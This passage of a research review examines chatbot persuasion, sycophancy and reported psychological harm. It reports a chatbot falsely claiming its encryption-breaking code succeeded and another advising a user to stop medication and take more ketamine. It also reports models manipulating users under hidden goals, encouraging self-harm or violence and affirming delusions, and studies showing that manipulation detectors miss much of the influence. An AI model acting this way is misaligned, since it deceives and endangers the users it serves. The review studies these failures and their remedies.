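Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI model with web search check 466,769 of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The share was lower when models were instructed to use facts, which was the most persuasive strategy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% with that instruction and 78% with other instructions. For GPT-4.5, it was 56% against 70% in one experiment and 72% against 82% in another.

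These percentages understate the change in what a participant read, because the number of claims rose too. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. The expected number of inaccurate claims is

number of claims × (1 − share that are accurate),

which comes to at least 9 with the instruction and about 2 at most without it.

The instruction called for "high-quality facts", but the model responded with more facts of lower average quality. A plausible reason is that any position has a limited number of well-known facts in its favour, so a model that needs 25 facts has to include some on which it is less reliable. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

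The false claims seem to have been a by-product of producing so much information, not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. This was a mild test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

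This suggests that a confidently stated false claim can persuade people simply by being one of many. Nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so readers have to rely on their general impression, and a long list of specifics makes the source seem knowledgeable. In the experiments on confident wording, longer explanations also increased trust.

An accurate list can still mislead by what it omits, as in the vaccine model. AIhub's report on this research, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), includes the same warning. A chatbot could tell the man on warfarin how ibuprofen reduces swelling, how quickly it works and how many people take it every day. If the chatbot didn't mention bleeding, these true statements would make the tablets seem safer.

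### A model that had only a goal

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) comes a little closer to unintended influence, because some participants talked to a model that had a goal but no instruction to manipulate. The paper defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", which, taken literally, excludes anything unintended. But its measurements don't depend on intent, because the researchers counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's replies, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

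The study covered 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **Cards.** Participants read a set of cards that favoured one option, with no AI involved.
- **Goal only.** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal of promoting one option, along with instructions not to deceive people or invent information.
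- **Told to manipulate.** Gemini 3 Pro had the same kind of goal and was also told to use the manipulative cues.

The table covers people who started out neutral or already leaning towards the promoted option. It gives the share who moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it.

| Topic | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
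| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On health, the model given only a goal strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did (300 of 600 people, or 50%, compared with 315 of 546, or 58%). The cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical subjects made it less engaging.

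This result doesn't show that chatbots are harmless when they discuss health. The cards were also one-sided, so the trial compared two attempts at persuasion. Half of the people who talked to the model still moved a long way towards the option it promoted. Both supplements were fictional, so participants had no earlier knowledge to compare with the model's claims.

The cues predicted success poorly. The researchers counted them only in the policy conversations, where cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet the two models strengthened beliefs almost equally often in these conversations. On finance and health, the model told to manipulate did somewhat better on some measures.

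People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, so they don't show that the tactics caused the difference. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The most relevant figure for unintended influence comes from a side experiment with simulated users, where cues appeared in 1.9% of Gemini's replies when the researchers asked it only to help the user reach a decision. The rate was 22.3% when they gave it a hidden goal and 64.5% when they told it to manipulate. Another AI model counted the cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set chosen to be difficult, so some of the 1.9% may be false alarms. Even so, most of this behaviour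 seems to require at least a goal.

### Everyday advice with a hidden incentive

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used questions more typical of what people ask chatbots than politics or invented supplements. Its 1,035 participants in Britain and the United States each chose a question they might really ask, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive that was bad for the user, such as making them dependent on it. In others, the incentive was good for the user, or the model had none and gave balanced advice. Some versions also received a profile of the user.

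Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 a related belief, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief that served that incentive. If 30% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%.

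The study's other headline figure, an average change of nearly 16 points, is less informative because it covers all the conversations, including those with the neutral chatbot, and counts movement in either direction. Some of that movement is just people placing a slider differently the second time. The researchers also measured beliefs only right after the conversation.

Shen and colleagues then ran the transcripts through several published methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. Scores for particular tactics were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. A general rating of the conversation's persuasiveness correlated slightly better, at 0.14. Language models that read the whole conversation and predicted the person's final rating reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. The transcripts therefore contained information about the influence, but the tactics that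 the detectors look for captured little of it.

This fits both Google DeepMind's result on cues and a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Shen and colleagues summarise. Participants in the experiment made financial and emotional decisions. A chatbot with only a hidden goal steered them towards harmful options nearly as well as one that also had a list of psychological strategies. A company that searches its chatbot's replies for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss most of the influence.

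### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers paid people to have all these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against each person's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

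The eight weeks of covert argument raised support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The covert effect could easily be zero, as its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation's effect was 0.36.

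The covert version had few chances to argue. Four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did come up, the chatbot typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain its weaker effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Timing may also have contributed, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas weeks could have passed between a covert remark and the measurement.

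These results are reassuring about a company that secretly wants to promote a policy, but less so about flattery. A flattering chatbot doesn't have to wait for a particular subject to come up, as one promoting a policy does. It can agree with whatever the user raises, so it has a chance to influence the user in nearly every personal conversation. It also supports the user's opinion instead of opposing it, and no participant in this experiment had a chatbot that did this.

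### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Arguments dense with facts can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

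Later trials have found similar effects. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The chatbots did this by disagreeing with people about something they cared about, so a chatbot can persuade people without flattering them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI can also strengthen conspiracy beliefs in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (January 2026). Their 2,724 participants were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version gave very similar results. Participants also rated the chatbot more favourably when it argued for the theory.

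The method therefore doesn't inherently work better for true claims than for false ones. But when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that false claims added nothing to persuasion. The difference is probably due to the topics, because there are plenty of true facts on both sides of a question about taxes or housing and very few in favour of a conspiracy theory. A model arguing for something false is more likely to need false claims, unless leaving out facts is enough.

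### Which mechanisms need no instruction

Dense factual argument is the most likely to persuade people when nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade, because chatbots already answer ordinary questions with long lists of specifics. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions, people's choices converged more when the standard chatbot stated more facts, even though nobody had told it to persuade. Ordinary product training can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its claims were accurate about 12.5 percentage points less often. OpenAI probably wasn't training the model to persuade people about British politics, though outsiders don't know what it changed.

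Facts alone don't move a user in any particular direction, and in these trials the researchers chose the direction. Sycophancy could set it instead, since a chatbot that gives many facts and chooses them to suit the user would be arguing for a particular view without being told to.

Emotional pressure is a weaker candidate, at least outside companion apps, because it rarely appeared when Gemini was only trying to help. A steady push towards one conclusion for all users is an even weaker candidate. Velez and colleagues had a reward model score replies to the same messages under the covert and the open instructions. It gave clearly higher scores to the replies under the covert instructions, so training on people's preferences would probably discourage a chatbot from openly campaigning.

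It is less certain how much one-sided facts strengthen existing opinions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations meant to weaken people's political views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, while conversations meant to strengthen them had no such effect. But Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that agreed with people made them more certain, and Gemini strengthened many people's leanings about the two funds. The difference may be that people have already heard most of the arguments for their own politics, but not for an investment they have just learned about. The man on warfarin had only half decided to take ibuprofen, so he was probably more like the investors.

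## Reported cases of serious harm

Most of the persuasion trials lasted only minutes, and no ethics board would approve one that tried to make people delusional. Evidence about the worst outcomes therefore comes from journalists, doctors, lawyers and researchers, who usually learn of a case after something has gone wrong.

The New York Times reported two cases from May 2025 in enough detail to show how they developed. Both involved men who were using ChatGPT in the weeks after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

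### Eugene Torres

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, first used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times story. In May he began asking it about simulation theory, the idea that people live inside a computer-generated copy of the world.

ChatGPT agreed with the idea and, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, told Torres he was one of the "Breakers", souls sent into false systems to wake them from within. Torres came to believe that he could escape only by unplugging his mind. He asked ChatGPT how to do that and told it which drugs he was taking. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2025), ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and have "minimal interaction"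 with people. He followed the advice about the drugs and cut ties with his friends and family. ChatGPT also told him that he would be able to fly, and he could have died if he had tried.

Torres says that less than a week into this, a message urging him to get mental help appeared and then vanished. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities* reports that ChatGPT attributed the message to outside interference.

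Torres eventually suspected flattery. "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth," he wrote, as quoted in Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*. ChatGPT replied that he was supposed to break. It claimed that it had broken 12 other people and that he was the first to survive and demand reform. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that this confession was still sycophancy because it again made Torres the hero. Torres believed the confession and kept talking to ChatGPT, convinced that he now had to protect its "morality".

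The technology blogger John Gruber (2025) objects that the Times story contains plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. Torres and his mother say he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. That is some evidence against an earlier illness, but nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode. Torres was also already taking ketamine, which can make the world seem unreal on its own.

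### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours in 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He gave the Times his whole conversation history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's account.

The conversation began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. The answers were accurate at first. Then Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the turning point. From then on the chatbot praised his ideas and helped him build them into a mathematical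 theory.

Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, was sceptical. Eight hours after his first question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

He grew closer to the chatbot over the following days, and on the fifth day he named it Lawrence, after a butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich. When he wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, ChatGPT encouraged him to eat and confirmed his breakthrough in the same reply.

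The most damaging falsehood came when Brooks asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to test whether the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments. When they made little progress, it falsely reported that they had succeeded, and Brooks didn't know enough to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the Times, said that chatbots' long, polished replies make such fakes look rigorous.

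If the theory could break encryption, the world was in danger, so ChatGPT told Brooks to warn people and drafted his messages to government agencies. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. This explanation made the lack of replies seem like evidence for the theory, when it should have counted against it.

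Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. All those answers came from the same conversation, so they gave him hardly any independent evidence. He also sent screenshots to his best friend, who got caught up in the excitement. The friend was mostly reading what ChatGPT had written, and in the mathematical models, outside sources protect the user only if their information is independent.

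The episode ended because Brooks described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long argument it said that the work was not real.

Gemini was probably no less prone to flattery than ChatGPT. When the Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 parts of the original conversation to continue, both answered much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had rejected the theory when Brooks presented it all at once in a new conversation. This difference fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier messages strongly influence its later ones.

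Experts disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist, who met him in July after it was over, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Psychiatry's standard manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Brooks gave up his belief when he got a clear contrary answer, so he may not meet that definition.

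### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore, who had commented on both men's conversations, later led a larger study of such logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Mehta and colleagues modelled the same people's messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of messages came from chats with GPT-4o and 11.8% from chats with GPT-5.

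Many of the conversations began with ordinary tasks. One person wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of the characters. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved the idea that AI is sentient.

The researchers drew up 28 labels, or codes, for what a message might contain. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, and a label counted if its score reached a threshold of 7 or, for the most serious codes, 9. To test the labels, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

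κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The AI agreed with the majority of human judges on 77.9% of the messages. They would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so κ was about 0.57. That is moderate agreement, not much lower than the 0.61 that the human judges reached among themselves on a similar measure. But the AI probably overcounts, since it applied 116 labels that the majority rejected and missed only 8 that the majority applied. Some labels were also much more reliable than others.

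| Label | Average share of messages | AI's labels that humans upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot says the user or their ideas have grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The percentages are averages across the participants, which stops the most talkative from dominating. One person's log contained 31% of all the messages.

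Moore and colleagues also report that more than 80% of chatbot messages showed some marker of sycophancy, though the caption to their chart gives the figure as more than 70%. Both figures include messages that only summarised what the user had said, which a good listener also does. Affirmation alone appeared in 65% of messages, so the finding that the chatbots frequently approved of these users doesn't depend on the weaker labels. But nobody applied the same labels to the conversations of people who came to no harm, and chatbots may affirm those users just as often.

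Chatbot messages were about twice as likely to endorse a delusion as users' messages were to express one. This may be partly because chatbots write longer messages, which have more room for a delusional statement.

### Declarations of affection

At least 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages at the same relative point.

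The calculation doesn't show that affection keeps people talking, because it adjusts for how far through the conversation a message came but not for who was writing. The same pattern would appear if some users fell in love with the chatbot but had very long conversations for another reason, such as loneliness. Relationship-seeking versions did increase attachment in Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial, so the causal explanation is plausible for at least part of the effect.

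### Replies to people in crisis

One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and checked each by hand. The chatbots acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or directed the person to sources of help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, the chatbots encouraged or assisted self-harm.

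Replies to violent thoughts looked worse. After 82 messages about harming other people, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. They encouraged it in 33.3% of cases according to the study's chart, but 17% according to its text.

These percentages are much less certain than they appear. Only three of the 19 users wrote more than four messages about suicide, and only two wrote more than four about violence, so the figures describe a handful of people. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the AI's labels for the replies. When human judges checked samples of the labels for encouraging or assisting self-harm and violence, they upheld three out of ten for each. Some of the replies were certainly dangerous, including one quoted in the paper that encouraged a user's plan for revenge, but it is unclear how often this happened. Even a low rate would be worrying,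 because a single such reply to a person in crisis could be fatal.

### Clinical reports

Unlike researchers reading chat logs, doctors can assess a patient's symptoms directly. In a Danish study published in 2026, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of a psychiatric service with nearly 54,000 patients. They found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis.

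Thirty-eight people are about 0.07% of the patients, but this isn't the rate of harm. Staff could record a chatbot's role only if the patient mentioned it and the staff member thought it worth writing down, so they probably missed cases. But a note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT doesn't show that the patient would have been well without it.

In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco published a case study of a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic before. She came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later. The chatbot encouraged the delusion, but she had also been losing sleep and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Before the relapse she stopped the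 antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily. With so many possible causes, even a detailed case history can't isolate the chatbot's effect.

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the same university, said in 2025 that he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms linked to long chatbot use. Most were young adults who were already vulnerable.

The cause is clearer in the case of a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after reading about the harms of salt and consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. Bromide is well known to cause these symptoms, so his doctors could explain the psychosis without attributing it to the chatbot's flattery or his attachment to it. They never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had recommended bromide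 for food or mentioned it as a substitute for some other purpose.

### The Human Line Project

The largest collection of personal accounts, from people in 22 countries, comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, set up in 2025. More than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. The group also supplied some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Brooks belongs to a support group of this kind.

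Michigan Public (2026) describes a Discord group that is mainly a place for peer support. Its members all spent hours in rambling conversations with chatbots that kept affirming them. One member, James, who had thought he was talking to a digital god, said every prompt gave him a rush of dopamine.

The 60% is a share of people who found and joined the group. People who consider themselves previously healthy may be more likely to blame a chatbot and look for others with the same experience, while people with a long-standing illness may already have a doctor and an explanation. Some members may also have had an undiagnosed illness. The figure is a good reason not to assume that only people with a psychiatric history are at risk, but it can't show how their risk compares with that of people without one.

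Selection can also hide cases. People who still believe in their discovery have no reason to join a support group, and people who have died cannot join one. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so their study couldn't have found that most people who complain about chatbots never had delusions. Some of its participants had also appeared in news stories, so the study and the press coverage partly describe the same people.

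### Whether the illness or the heavy use came first

Someone who becomes manic sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas. That person could easily spend 14 hours a day discussing a theory of everything with a chatbot. The long conversations would then be an early symptom of the illness, even if they looked like its cause in the logs.

Some people were clearly ill beforehand. Alexander Taylor, whose story also appeared in the Times, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia before he fell in love with a chatbot character called Juliet and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. Police shot him dead after a violent confrontation at home. Machines also appeared in delusions long before chatbots existed. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed a machine was influencing them, sometimes through invisible wires.

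A user's earlier illness would not rule out the chatbot as a cause of harm, because it could still make the illness worse. Tausk's patients only imagined their machine, whereas ChatGPT did tell Torres to change his medication. Vasan thought that ChatGPT had accelerated and intensified Brooks's delusion.

As with OpenAI's weekly estimates, some of these cases would have happened anyway. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, which is close to what population studies have found. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so one would expect

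0.00025 × 700,000,000 = 175,000

first episodes a year among them by coincidence. Many of these people would have discussed their new beliefs with ChatGPT, and some would have saved the conversation.

Researchers could estimate the chatbot's contribution by comparing people who had a first psychotic episode with similar people who didn't, looking at how both groups had used chatbots before the first symptoms appeared. Chatbot companies hold most of the necessary records. Moore and colleagues want them to give independent researchers anonymised reports of harm, and of borderline cases in which nobody was harmed.

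### The lawsuits

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, but a complaint contains one side's allegations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that a companion app had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into a harmful attachment before his suicide. A federal judge let product liability claims go forward, but Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so a jury won't decide whether the app contributed to Setzer's death.

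In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Brooks, one of the plaintiffs, now has a financial interest in how people understand his case, though the transcript predates the suit.

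More suits followed in 2026. Michael Lines alleges that weeks of conversation with ChatGPT led him to believe first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God, and that he nearly died in a suicide attempt. According to Ars Technica (2026), the logs show that ChatGPT persisted even after he said he was worried that he was delusional. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the two groups behind the November suits, announced three new cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

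By then the group and its partners had filed about a dozen earlier complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that many of these are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases together, but it does not determine whether the allegations are true.

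Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They also present the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. That intent would be hard to prove from chat logs alone, because a habit the company never wanted could produce the same messages. The allegation about safety claims doesn't depend on proving an intent to manipulate, since a company can mislead customers about a fault it didn't mean to create.

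A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI may find that argument harder to make about delusions, because it had publicly acknowledged that its April 2025 update was sycophantic before Brooks asked his first question about pi.

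## Tests of remedies

Many people suing OpenAI will have to show that the company could have made ChatGPT safer at a reasonable cost. Researchers and developers have tried changing how models behave, making them express doubt, flagging manipulative replies on the screen and showing users notices. Most of their tests measure what the chatbot writes, and far fewer measure whether people end up with better beliefs or decisions.

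### Making the model less agreeable

Developers can train a model not to follow its user's opinion. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which researchers trained Google's PaLM models on artificial examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. Afterwards, the models repeated users' opinions less often and stopped agreeing with users who endorsed wrong sums. The method worked best when the researchers left out claims the model couldn't already identify as true or false, presumably because a model can't learn to favor facts over the user's opinion if it lacks those facts.

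Changing a model's instructions takes fewer resources than retraining it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content as either a question or a statement. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while AI graders scored sycophancy 24 percentage points higher in replies to statements. The models also agreed more when a statement used "I am convinced" rather than "I believe".

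The researchers then had the model turn each statement into a question before answering. If the man on warfarin remarked that a few days of ibuprofen should be fine, the model would rewrite this as "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" and answer that question. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting. It costs companies so little that they have no obvious reason to refuse it, and users can do it themselves by asking a question instead of stating an opinion. But the test used single, artificial messages about matters with no clear right answer, so it doesn't show whether the man would have got a correct warning.

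Adding a second check on each reply takes more time and computing power, as does rewriting any draft that fails. *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) describes a system that looks for pressure from the user and has an auditor reject sycophantic drafts, which the model must then rewrite. In 437 scenarios designed to invite false answers, sycophantic replies fell from 9.6% to 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 46.0% to 14.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because all the scenarios invited false answers, the result doesn't show how often the auditor would push the model to contradict a user who was right.

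The problem is harder to fix in long conversations. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested several instructions in conversations between a model, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5, and simulated deluded users. When told to be honest, the model pushed back, but it was affirming the delusion again within a few turns. It criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them on their own.

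Luthra suspects that the model's own earlier approval outweighs a brief correction, but hasn't tested this explanation, and the experiment was small. Still, it fits Mehta and colleagues' results from real conversations, as well as Gemini's rejection of Allan Brooks's theory in a new conversation. If the explanation is right, a company could have a fresh copy of the model judge a user's claims without seeing the earlier conversation.

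In October 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech reported a 73.8% fall in replies that affirm delusions, also in tests with simulated users. The percentage is relative, so it doesn't show how many such replies remained. The same reduction would take a rate of 50% to about 13%, or 10% to under 3%.

Some simulated users follow a fixed script. For *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a clinician wrote 12-turn conversations in which the user moves from loneliness or anxiety to a first delusional idea, then to a fixed belief, and then to a plan to act on it. The user states the delusion openly in some versions and hides it behind innocent-sounding requests in others. Because the script continues the same way whatever the chatbot replies, the test can't show whether a better reply would have helped anyone.

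### OpenAI's fixes

Companies can also measure a fix in real use. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians, training it to avoid affirming delusions and to encourage contact with other people. The company compared the updated model with the 15 August version in real conversations and in an automated test of difficult ones. Clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o.

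| Subject of the conversation | Fall in undesired replies, real use | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Acceptable replies, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians' ratings show the smallest improvement, although GPT-4o should have been easier to beat than GPT-5, which OpenAI had earlier said gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. The clinicians rated especially difficult conversations, which may partly explain why the improvement was smaller than in real use. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same written definitions of a good reply to train the model and to score it, and a model can learn to meet a definition without giving replies that a psychiatrist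 would consider good. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI didn't report whether users fared any better.

Outside researchers have seen improvement at some companies but not others. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, a team from the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with an invented user who had symptoms of psychosis. The newer ChatGPT model and Claude calmed the conversation, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions.

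Fixes like these needn't make ordinary conversations less pleasant. OpenAI later added safety summaries, which help ChatGPT detect a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over many messages. In the company's own tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

### Complaints about a colder model

Replacing a warm model altogether provoked much more resistance. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, who began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one user wrote. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of the protesters' posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and about 13% described practical dependence, such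 as work routines built around it.

Those posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how widespread the feeling was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers about 57,000 posts, but it still describes people who chose to complain. The complaints also don't establish that the newer models were less empathetic. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no published study had measured this before.

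OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal because it is a share of all users, including free users who couldn't choose the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

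ChatGPT now has settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which may satisfy people who miss the friendly tone without bringing back the flattery. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, warm models made more errors than cold ones, and even an instruction to be warm often reduced accuracy. Companies that offer such settings should therefore check for mistakes at every level.

Companies have reasons both to keep flattery and to remove it. Cheng and colleagues found that users tend to prefer it, and *LLM Sycophancy* reports that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation seek it as emotional support. But the attorneys general of 44 states have pressed AI executives in a letter about harm to children and teenagers (Georgetown Law, 2025), and the lawsuits could prove expensive.

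### Expressions of uncertainty

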